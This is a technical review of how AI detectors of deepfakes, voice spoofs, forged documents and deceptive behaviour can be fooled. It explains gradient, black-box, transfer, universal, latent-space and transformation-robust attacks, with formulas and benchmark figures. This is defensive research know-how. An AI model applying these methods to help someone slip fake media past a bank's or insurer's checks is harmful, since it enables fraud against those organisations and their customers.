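# Adversarial robustness of AI systems that detect fraud and deception in images, audio and video

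## What do these detectors look at, and what counts as fooling one?

Adversarial robustness is an AI model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has deliberately changed its input to make it fail. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the change itself, often too slight for a person to see or hear, is called a perturbation. Robustness matters for fraud because banks, insurers, border agencies and online platforms now leave many judgments about authenticity to detectors. These are models that take an image, audio recording or video and return a score for how likely it is to be fake, altered or deceptive.

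Much ordinary business depends on those scores. People identify themselves with a photo of a passport, banks process deposits from pictures of cheques, employers refund expenses based on photographed receipts, and insurers pay for dents they have seen only in images. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that image generators can now fabricate all of these pictures.

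### Five kinds of detector

Deepfake detectors work on images and video. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that AI has generated or altered to depict something that did not happen. Older face swaps paste a generated face into a real frame, so the pasted region differs slightly from its surroundings in colour, sharpness or noise. Newer generators synthesise the entire frame and leave no seam, but most of them end with a decoder, a network that turns a compressed internal code into pixels, and the decoder leaves faint traces. The detector in *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) is trained on both kinds of trace and averages its scores over up to 32 frames of a video. Other detectors rely on blinking, the tiny colour changes that a pulse makes in the skin, or lips that do not match the speech (*Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*,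 2026). For synthetic pictures in general, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that use frequency patterns from the generator's upsampling steps, and others that measure how differently a generative model reconstructs a camera image and a synthetic one.

Voice authentication uses two models. The speaker verifier compares the caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer, and the spoofing countermeasure classifies the speech as human or machine-made. A good clone may pass the verifier, so the countermeasure has to detect it. Countermeasures can rely on different cues even when their error rates are similar. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) traced the decisions of three such countermeasures on 100 recordings. AASIST relied mostly on the gaps in speech, where it treated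 unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA relied on short stretches of articulation such as "s" sounds, and SLS on word endings and missing frequency bands. A natural breath often made all three more likely to classify the speech as human.

A face liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Attackers usually try to fool it with printed photos, replayed videos, masks or model heads. The check looks mostly for surface cues, such as inconsistent edges, distorted colour, the moiré pattern of a screen or traces of a mask's manufacture. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* that developers usually train liveness checks and deepfake detectors separately, which leaves both weak against unknown or mixed attacks.

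Document checks have more to compare against because identity cards follow strict templates. Genuine cards of the same type and period look much alike, so an odd one stands out. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) surveys detectors that search for screen moiré, printer dot patterns, wrong fonts or spacing, and fields that contradict each other. Photographs sent with insurance claims have no such template, since cars can be damaged in many different ways. Insurers can run software that detects AI-generated images, and Debevoise also suggests asking for several angles, a reference object that shows the scale, or the original file.

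Lie detectors differ from the other detectors because the recording and the person in it are both genuine, so the model can judge only behaviour. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, describe a 2026 competition whose organisers supplied measurements of facial muscle movement, gaze and emotion, along with spectrograms of the voice. Each model returned a score from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as a lie. The best team got 71.35% of clips right. The runner-up got 57.62%, and its F1 score (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) was 7.69 out of 100, which implies that almost all of its correct answers fell in one of the two classes. When a detector is this weak, there may be no reliable answer for an attacker to change.

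### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each input a score s. The system flags the input if s is at or above a threshold τ and accepts it otherwise. A miss is a fake that the system accepts, and a false alarm is a genuine input that it flags. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses. Speech researchers often reverse these conventions. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest ASVspoof challenge, a public contest in detecting spoofed speech. In those results, a high score means genuine and a "miss" is genuine speech that the system rejects.

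Researchers like to sum up a detector in a figure that does not depend on any particular τ:

- The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent.
- AUC is the area under the curve that plots caught fakes against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

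Attack success rate, by contrast, depends on the threshold. It is the detector's miss rate on inputs crafted to fool it, meaning the share of them it accepts as genuine.

Reported equal error rates for the best speech detectors are now very low, but a detector's rate can vary widely between attacks. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper, cites an academic leaderboard on which four commercial systems have rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on the ASVspoof 5 test recordings. The countermeasure in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) has an overall rate of 3.60% on the same data, but its rate is 0.48% on the easiest attack and 7.74% on the hardest.

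There is a more practical trouble with the equal error rate. Finding the threshold where the two errors match requires knowing which inputs are fake, and an operator has to choose τ before any of them arrive. The ASVspoof organisers therefore switched to a cost:

cost(τ) = 1.90 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The 1.90 is (1/10) × (0.95/0.05), which assumes that 5% of inputs are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine speaker. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) gives the first results under this rule. The best detector in the contest that allowed outside training data had an equal error rate of 2.59% and a cost of 0.075 at the best possible threshold. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, its cost was 1.0, because every score fell on the "genuine" side and the system would have accepted every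 fake. Rescaling the scores fixes this fairly easily.

A shift in the inputs can do the same damage later, even if the operator chose the threshold carefully. Staněk and colleagues took AASIST's internal representation of silence, in both real and fake recordings, and blended it with that of average genuine silence. The equal error rate rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, but the share of fakes accepted at the old threshold rose from 4.06% to 99.99%. The scores of real and fake recordings had shifted towards "genuine" together, which largely preserved their order but moved nearly all the fakes past the threshold. An outsider could not make this edit, because it was inside the model, but the result is a good reason to distrust any claim of robustness that rests on AUC or equal error rate alone.

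Fraud is also rare, so most of the people a detector flags may be honest. If a bank runs 1,000,000 checks, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a detector that catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest cases will flag about 21 honest customers for every fraudster it catches. An attack that raises the miss rate from 5% to 80% would increase the number of missed frauds from 50 to 800.

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
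|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 950 | 200 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Total alarms | 20,930 | 20,180 |
| Missed frauds | 50 | 800 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 4.5% | 1.0% |

Missed frauds rise sixteenfold while total alarms fall by only 3.6%. The same fall would occur if the false-alarm rate drifted from 2% to 1.925%, which something as ordinary as a new phone camera could cause. An operator who watches only the number of alarms may therefore notice nothing. The evidence is in the accepted cases, which people tend to examine only after losses appear.

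When fraud is rare, even an accurate detector's flags are often wrong. Jia and colleagues calculate that if 1% of items are synthetic, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items will be right in about 48% of its flags. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) use the same error rates in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* and find that the share falls to 8.3% when 0.1% of items are attacks. Combining several detectors doesn't always help. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) calculates from measured error rates that when 1% of images are synthetic, 13% of an ensemble's alerts are correct, compared with 57% for a single detector, because the ensemble raised false alarms 9.4 times as often.

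Operators who cannot accept so many false alarms set the threshold high, and at a high threshold a good ranking may be of little use. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of image detectors, the open-source model that ranked fakes above real pictures most reliably still missed many fakes at its default setting. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore emphasizes the share of fakes a detector catches while flagging only 1% of genuine inputs. A high threshold also helps an attacker, who only needs to push a fake's score just below τ. Plain accuracy is the worst measure, because a program that always answers "honest" is right in 99.9% of the bank's million checks.

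### Three ways to fail

Saying that a fake "fooled" a detector can mean one of three things. The first is that the fake is simply better, and its maker may not even know the detector exists. Ho and colleagues note that high-resolution generators can now imitate blink timing, steady gaze and pulse, and that newer video generators remove much of the frame-to-frame flicker that older detectors relied on.

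Sometimes a detector fails because the input is of an unfamiliar kind. The best face detector that Yermakov and colleagues compared with their own reached a mean AUC of 96.2% on ten datasets of pasted faces, but no earlier detector got above 78.1% on five datasets of fully synthesised faces. Capturing an existing fake a second time, for example by photographing a screen, can also make it unfamiliar. Jia and colleagues cite tests on such recaptured fakes in which several established detectors scored between 0.1% and 46.3%. Unfamiliar input can cause false alarms too. The three speech countermeasures that Staněk and colleagues examined tended to mistake heavy compression in genuine recordings for signs of synthesis.

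Sometimes a person has optimised the input against the detector, searching for a perturbation δ that brings s(x + δ) below τ while x still looks or sounds the same. Only this is adversarial in the strict sense. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) also lists adversarial adaptation separately from unseen manipulation methods and shifts in the data. Seven of the 16 attacks in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation were adversarial, aimed at the countermeasure, the speaker verifier or both. Wang and colleagues report that these attacks reduced the performance of even many otherwise good systems.

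Fraud can exploit all three, and defenders need to distinguish them because the remedies differ. Training on the missing kind of example can fix failures caused by unfamiliarity. Yermakov and colleagues, for example, raised the AUC on fully synthesised faces to 95.6% by adding real frames that they had passed through a decoder. But an attacker who optimises against the detector can run the search again on the retrained model. A high score on ordinary fakes, however varied, therefore doesn't show that a detector can withstand this kind of attack.

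A fake can be both better made and optimised against a detector, so the two categories overlap. For ASVspoof 5, contributors tuned their voice-cloning systems by checking the results against detection models, and only some of the fakes then received an adversarial filter. A clone from a system tuned this way is a better fake and, to a degree, an optimised one. The same is true of the fake a fraudster keeps after making twenty and testing which one passes.

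### What the attacker knows, and where the input enters

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. This is the worst case for the defender and the normal case for academic detectors, because researchers often publish their models, as Yermakov and colleagues do. Banks and insurers have strong reasons to keep theirs secret.

A black-box attacker can at most query the model and learn from each answer. An attacker with no access at all has to attack a surrogate model that they own and hope for transfer, meaning that the adversarial example also works on a model it was not built on. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) tests a black-box attack on voice systems, specifically three countermeasures and three speaker verifiers, one of them a commercial service.

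For ASVspoof 5, the organisers trained surrogate detection models for contributors to query, and the finished fakes then went to detectors the contributors had never seen. Two baseline detectors with architectures that had done well in earlier editions had equal error rates above 29%. These error rates should not be attributed entirely to attacks transferring from the surrogates, since Wang and colleagues suggest that rougher, non-studio recordings and more advanced voice generators may both have contributed.

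Attacks also differ in where the false material enters the system. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts it in front of the sensor, for example by wearing a mask, holding a printed face or forged card up to a phone, or playing a recording to a microphone. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera or microphone and feeds the material in as data. Das and colleagues stress that a detector relying on traces of print, screens or recapture may fail on an injected image, because the image never had a physical form.

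The point of entry also affects how much of an adversarial perturbation reaches the detector. A perturbation on a printed page has to survive the printer, the lighting and the lens, whereas an injected file can arrive with the attacker's pixels intact unless the system compresses or resizes it. In the ASVspoof 5 telephone scenario, synthetic speech is injected directly into the line, without passing through a loudspeaker or microphone. Claim photographs and receipts are ordinarily submitted through an upload form, so an attacker can inject a file without breaking into the system.

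## How is an input built to fool a detector?

A detector receives a photograph or a recording as a list of numbers, so an attacker can look for the small change to those numbers that lowers the "fake" score most. Image models often take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the attacker may adjust all 150,528 numbers.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, write the attacker's problem in a form that comes down to this:

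find the δ that minimises m(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the fake, δ is the perturbation, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any single number. The margin m measures how far the score s lies above the threshold τ:

m(x) = logit(s(x)) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The detector flags x if m(x) is zero or more and accepts it if m(x) is negative. The limit ε keeps the change δ hard to notice. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255. Mamede and colleagues allow changes of up to 8/255. Some attacks instead limit the overall length of δ or the number of pixels that change.

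### One step along the gradient

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient of m, which gives, for each number in the input, how fast the margin would rise if that number rose slightly. This is cheap, because the same calculation (backpropagation) is how developers train the network in the first place. Write gᵢ for the gradient's value at the i-th number. For a small perturbation,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

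Each term depends on only one δᵢ, so the attacker can minimise them separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to lower that number by the full ε, and if gᵢ is negative, to raise it by ε. In one line:

δ = −ε · sign(∇m(x))

The margin then falls by about ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this technique, the fast gradient sign method, for image recognition in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their formula has a plus sign because they increase the model's error, but for a fake, more error means a lower "fake" score. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the method produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a neural network of the time.

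### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a detector that multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For such a linear model the approximation above is exact. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs, and the attacker changes every value by 1/255, a single brightness level. The total shifts by

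150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.90

If the detector was 98% sure that the picture was fake, its log-odds were ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89. After the attack they are 3.89 − 5.90 = −2.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. (Pixels that are already fully black or white cannot move in both directions, which reduces the shift a little.)

Each change shifts the total by only about 0.00004, but all 150,528 shift it in the same direction. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, since about half of its changes shift the total the other way. If all the weights have the same size, random changes of one level typically shift the total by about 0.015, and the detector's confidence stays at 98%. The possible shift also depends on the number of values in the input. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with the same average weight, changes of one level could shift the total by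 at most 0.12.

The attacker needs only part of the shift. A shift of 3.89 is enough to get below a threshold of 50%, so about a third of the values could stay unchanged. At a threshold of 90%, the attacker has to change fewer than 30% of them.

### Many steps, and the smallest change that works

Real detectors are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image moves, and one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it works like this:

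1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or that has left the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops improving.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇m(xₜ))), where Π pulls the values back. The search may get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but the model's error was nearly the same at all of them, so an attacker seldom needs a lucky starting point or many restarts.

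Projected gradient descent fixes the size of the change and looks for the lowest score. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that works. For a detector with two answers, their objective is

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ)

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation. The second falls as the detector moves towards "genuine" until the margin reaches −κ, after which the search can improve only by shrinking the perturbation. A larger κ produces a fake that the detector classifies as genuine by a wider margin. The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image hardly changes and the detector still flags it. If it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by binary search, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000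 steps each. To keep pixel values valid without clipping them, they wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w.

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven versions of the objective's second term. The worst, which most earlier attacks had used, is based on the model's probability and needed about three times as much distortion as the best. When the model gives its answer a probability close to 1, small changes to the input hardly affect that probability, so c, the weight on the second term, has to be enormous for the search to make progress. Near the decision boundary the probability responds strongly, and the same c is about a million times too large. Log-odds don't flatten out in this way. With the improved objective, Carlini and Wagner could in one extreme case change an image model's answer by altering only the lowest-order bit of each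 pixel.

### Why are models vulnerable at all?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the arithmetic of the linear example explains why neural networks have adversarial examples. In their view, the networks are too close to linear because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Earlier researchers had suspected that the networks were too irregular. The linear explanation also accounts for adversarial examples in very simple classifiers.

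Later measurements only partly support the linear explanation. Many networks apply one linear rule within each small region of possible inputs and a different rule in the next. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner had found that the model's raw score for the wrong answer rises almost in a straight line along such a path. Both findings can be true, because the score's slope may change only slightly at each boundary. The linear sum is therefore a good guide to how small changes accumulate, but it doesn't explain what the model has learned that makes its output so easy to change.

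A rival explanation is that the perturbation changes real evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

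useful: average of y · f(x) is above zero

robust: average of [the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] is above zero

Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, including those that are not robust. A model may therefore rely on highly predictive patterns that people cannot see, and a tiny perturbation can reverse these patterns.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) reports an experiment on image classifiers. The researchers altered each training picture slightly until a model misclassified it, then labelled it with the model's wrong answer. A dog that the model took for a cat was labelled "cat", so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A new model trained on this set still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The invisible patterns added by the alterations must therefore have carried real information about cats and dogs,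 since nothing else in the set connected the pictures to their labels.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten classes, where guessing would get 10% right. The new model got 62% right when the wrong labels were assigned at random. It got 33% right when every class was given the label of the next class, so that the visible content always indicated the wrong answer.

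Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples that this theory doesn't cover. They trained four more copies of a model from different random starting points and checked whether perturbations aimed at the original also affected the copies. Some had almost no effect on the copies, so they must have exploited quirks of the original's weights. Such perturbations were common only when the changes were very small. By one measure, they accounted for 64% of successful attacks at a limit of 1/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. When Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, about 86% of the perturbations built to exploit quirks stopped working, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

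More recent work looks at superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A change aimed at one concept then disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in small artificial models that this overlap is enough to create adversarial examples, and that the best attack can be predicted from the geometry of the overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause, though it notes that no explanation is widely accepted. The explanations are compatible with one another. The most useful point for fraud detection, which Ilyas and colleagues and Stevinson and colleagues both make, is that models that learn from similar data tend to develop similar weaknesses, so an attack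 on one may work on another.

### Attacking a model through its answers

If a detector returns its score, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from outside. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a small random pattern u to the image, subtract the same pattern from the image, and compare the two scores. If adding the pattern gives the higher score, the attacker should move away from it. Repeating this with n patterns of size σ gives the estimate

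g ≈ 1/(2nσ) × Σ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

and the attacker uses g in projected gradient descent as if it were the true gradient. Each estimate costs 2n queries and is noisy, but over many steps the errors partly cancel.

Random search can require fewer queries to the model. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) begins by covering the image with faint vertical stripes. It then picks a random square, shifts the colours inside it by the maximum amount, queries the model for the new score, and keeps the change only if the score is better for the attacker. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Because the method uses no gradients, it also works on models whose gradients are misleading. One model hardened against attack got 59.8% of answers right under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts, but only 16.7% under Square Attack. A detector that withstands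 gradient attacks may therefore still be easy to fool.

Many systems return only "accepted" or "rejected". Far from the decision boundary, small changes all get the same answer, so an attacker learns nothing from them. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) therefore works along the boundary. To apply the method to a detector, an attacker would start with an image that the detector accepts, such as a genuine photograph, and blend it towards the fake until the answer is about to change. The attacker then tries a batch of small random changes and compares the average of the accepted changes with the average of the rejected ones to estimate which direction leads further into the accepted region. After a step in that direction, the attacker can blend in more of the fake. Repeating these steps makes the image look more and more like the fake while the detector continues to accept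 it.

The cost depends heavily on what the system reveals.

| Source | What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Any wrong answer | 31 to 197 on average, depending on the model |
| Ilyas and colleagues (2018) | All scores | One chosen wrong answer | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues (2018) | Top answer and its score | One chosen wrong answer | 49,624 (median) |
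| Ilyas and colleagues (2018) | Top answer only | One chosen wrong answer | 2.7 million (median) |

All these attacks targeted models that sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, with changes of up to 0.05, or almost 13 brightness levels. A fraud detector has only two answers, so the only wrong answer for a fake is "genuine", and the figures for "any wrong answer" are the closer comparison. Yes/no attacks also need far fewer queries now than in 2018. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the number in the thousands, compared with dozens for the best attacks that use scores.

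Even thousands of queries may be too many in practice when the target is an insurer's claims process or a bank's identity check. Each query may be an application under somebody's name, and a long run of nearly identical pictures is itself suspicious. A public image service allows far more queries. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's in 2019, at which 11,550 queries would take about six minutes and 2.7 million would take 25 hours. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) treats attacks that need many queries as often infeasible and tests transfer instead.

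### Attacking a surrogate and hoping

A transfer attack needs no queries, and the attacker submits the finished fake only once. To improve the odds, the attacker can use several surrogates together and minimise their average margin:

minimise (1/K) × [m₁(x + δ) + m₂(x + δ) + … + m_K(x + δ)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

A perturbation that fools several different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) describes RAID, a public collection of 72,000 adversarial images that Eddoubi and colleagues created by perturbing images to fool an ensemble of seven detectors.

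How often an adversarial example transfers from one model to another depends on the pair. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, combining six network designs with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes, and tested adversarial examples built on each detector against all the others. They used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attack methods, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that averages over random transformations. Both attacks succeeded almost every time on the model they were built on. On other models, the average success rate was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the Carlini–Wagner version.

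Success rates varied widely around those averages. With AutoAttack, using a model with the same network design as the target detector raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. With the Carlini–Wagner version, using a model with the same pretraining raised it by 21 points, and training both on the same fakes raised it by 19. Developers often start from the same few pretrained models, which anyone can download, so an attacker may be able to guess part of how a secret detector was built.

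Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one of many adversarial versions of a fake would get past the detector. The average was 64.5%, even after they left out surrogates that had the target's network design or were trained on all the same fakes. Their design implies 60 versions of each picture for most targets, and 80 for detectors trained on every type of fake. The 64.5% rate is therefore a fair estimate for an attacker who can keep submitting new versions. It is far too high for an attacker with one try, who could reach it only by knowing in advance which version to send.

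Transfer can also work in only one direction. Awad and colleagues trained an attack on a detector called RINE and used it against another, GramNet, which then caught only 6% of the fakes. When they trained the attack on GramNet and used it against RINE, RINE still caught 96%. A failed transfer may therefore show only that the surrogate was a poor choice.

Detectors that work on the same principle may share more of their weaknesses. Some detectors judge an image by how closely a generative model can reconstruct it. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes attacks that were built with one generator's autoencoder (the part that compresses and rebuilds the image) and remained effective against detectors that used the autoencoders of two other generators. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) also finds detectors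 of this kind highly vulnerable when the attacker doesn't know the target's training data or exact method.

An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier yes/no attack that needed far fewer queries because it used a surrogate's gradient to choose which changes to try.

### One perturbation for many fakes

The methods so far start again for every image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that lowers the score of many inputs at once. To find it, the attacker minimises the average margin over a collection of fakes x₁, x₂, … instead of the margin of one:

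minimise the average of m(xⱼ + δ) over all j, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The attacker can then add the same δ to new fakes without further calculation, which is especially useful for video because it has many frames. Since one pattern has to work on every input, it is usually less effective than a tailored perturbation of the same size. Mamede and colleagues report that Neekhara and colleagues (2021) reused one perturbation across frames and whole videos, and that it transferred to detection systems it was not built on.

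Awad and colleagues instead use a small network that rewrites each image in a single pass. They train it on a surrogate, with one penalty if the surrogate does not label the image "genuine" and another for changing the picture too much. Training takes less than two and a half hours on average. Each image then takes about 13 milliseconds, compared with between 0.4 and 16 seconds for two step-by-step attacks. Including training time, the network is faster after between 608 and 7,956 images, depending on the detector and the attack it is compared with. It would be pointless for a handful of forged receipts but could benefit an operation that produces fakes in bulk.

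### Changing the content instead of the pixels

If a generator made the fake, the attacker can also adjust the generator's input. A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image G(z). The attacker looks for a nearby code z′ that minimises m(G(z′)). Every pixel may change by far more than ε, but the changes affect what the image shows, such as the features of a face, rather than adding noise. Mamede and colleagues cite a 2024 attack called AVA, which got past deepfake detectors by changing facial attributes in this way.

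Diffusion models, which create an image from noise in many small steps, make this search harder. Each step pulls the image back towards what the prompt or class label describes, which can undo the attacker's change. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes an attack that instead changes the condition guiding these steps. In a simplified demonstration with eight queries per step for each attack, the ordinary attack fooled the target in 10% of runs, while the one that searched over conditions did so in 49%. In full-size tests on object recognisers, the paper's attacks used 360 or 720 queries per image.

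A picture can change a great deal and still look natural, so the limit ε is not a useful measure of quality here. Researchers instead measure realism and similarity to the original, though Awad and colleagues note that no such measure fully replaces a test with human viewers.

### Making the change survive

To make a perturbation survive compression or re-recording, the attacker can include the damage in the calculation. If T is a random transformation, the objective becomes

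minimise the average over T of max(m(T(x + δ)) + κ, 0), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

This is called expectation over transformation. At every step, the attacker draws several random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and follows the average gradient. Mamede and colleagues used ten transformations per step for 100 steps, with rotations of up to 3 degrees, shifts of up to 3% of the picture, scale changes of up to 3%, and slight noise. An attacker who expected compression, resizing or re-recording would add simulations of those to T. Some of these need an approximation. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and rounding has no useful gradient.

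Each step takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary one, and the simulation has to resemble what will really happen to the file. Averaging over transformations may also help an attack transfer to other models. In Mamede and colleagues' tests, an attack that did this transferred better than AutoAttack, although the two also differed in other ways. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that this may be because perturbations that exploit one model's quirks tend to fail after a crop or a rotation, so a search that includes such transformations should discard most of them.

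### Are detectors of fake media especially exposed?

There is a good argument that deepfake detectors are easier to fool than object recognisers. A cat still has the shape of a cat after a tiny perturbation, so an object recogniser that relied on shape alone would be hard to fool. A deepfake detector may have no comparable feature to rely on. If people can't tell a good fake from a real image or recording, the remaining differences must be ones they don't notice, such as the traces of a decoder or unusually clean silence. A change that is equally hard to notice can often remove or imitate such traces. In terms of the fragile-features explanation, the features useful for detecting fakes may be mostly non-robust.

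Ordinary image processing gives some support to this. When Awad and colleagues saved fakes as JPEG files at a quality setting of 75, without attacking them, the average share that four detectors caught fell from 90% to 55%. JPEG compression discards detail that people are unlikely to miss, and this apparently included much of the evidence that the images were fake. Doubling the size of the images, by contrast, made almost no difference.

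It is reasonable to infer that fake-media detectors are easier to fool than other image models, but nobody in this literature has compared them under equal conditions. Object recognisers can also be fooled by extremely small changes, as Carlini and Wagner showed by altering only the lowest-order bits of an image's pixels.

Fraudsters have one advantage over the attackers in most experiments: they do not have to preserve a particular original. Researchers require the altered image to stay close to its original so that they can be sure the correct answer has not changed. A fraudster's picture only has to look real and show the right face or dent. If the fraudster cannot make one version fool the detector, they can generate another with a different background or lighting and try again.

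## How well do detectors of fake images and video withstand attack?

The first attacks on detectors of fake images used methods that had already fooled object recognisers. In 2019, Huang and colleagues showed that small perturbations could mislead models trained to recognise forged faces. In 2020, Carlini and Farid attacked a detector of synthetic images that had an AUC of 95%. According to *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), the AUC fell to 0.05% when the attackers knew the detector's weights and to 22% when they did not. Both figures are below 50%, which means that the detector usually rated a fake as more genuine than a real photograph.

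In 2021, Hussain and colleagues showed that faint changes to deepfake videos could still fool detectors after video compression. Platforms compress almost every video they receive, which might have removed the changes.

### Changing the picture instead of adding noise

Most of this early work added noise to a finished fake. Carlini and Farid also searched for an adversarial latent code, but only with full knowledge of the detector. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, added no noise and had no access to the target detectors, not even to query them.

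They started with 1,000 fake faces and StyleCLIP, an image generator that edits a face to match a short text, for example by adding a smile, lipstick or glasses. For each face, they adjusted the generator's own weights over 50 rounds to minimise

a · (classification loss) + b · (perceptual loss)

The classification loss falls as a surrogate detector becomes more confident that the edited face is real. The perceptual loss keeps the quality from collapsing by measuring how much the picture differs from the original, using the internal features of an image-recognition network. The constants a and b balance the two losses. Each surrogate was a classifier built on a large pretrained image model that anyone can download. One picture took 39 seconds on a rented graphics processor, or about 840 pictures for $10.

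The search did not have to preserve the person's identity, which would matter a great deal to someone impersonating a real customer.

The eight target detectors date from 2018 to 2023. Abdullah and colleagues retrained them on images from the type of generator the attacker would use, which gave them a better chance than they would normally have. Two of the detectors rely on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The table shows the share of fakes each detector caught before the attack and after its most effective version. The figures in the last column are calculated from the percentage falls that Abdullah and colleagues report.

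| Detector | Main evidence | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | Frequency patterns | 99.6% | 11.6% |
| DE-FAKE | CLIP features of the image and of an automatic caption | 78.8% | 15.7% |
| MesoNet | Medium-scale detail | 99.5% | 23.8% |
| Resynthesis | Errors left when a network rebuilds the image | 98.7% | 25.7% |
| CNN-F | Traces learned by a convolutional network | 97.1% | 28.3% |
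| Gram-Net | Texture statistics | 99.6% | 52.6% |
| Patch-Forensics | Flaws in small patches | 91.3% | 53.9% |
| UnivCLIP | CLIP features of the image | 92.2% | 80.7% |

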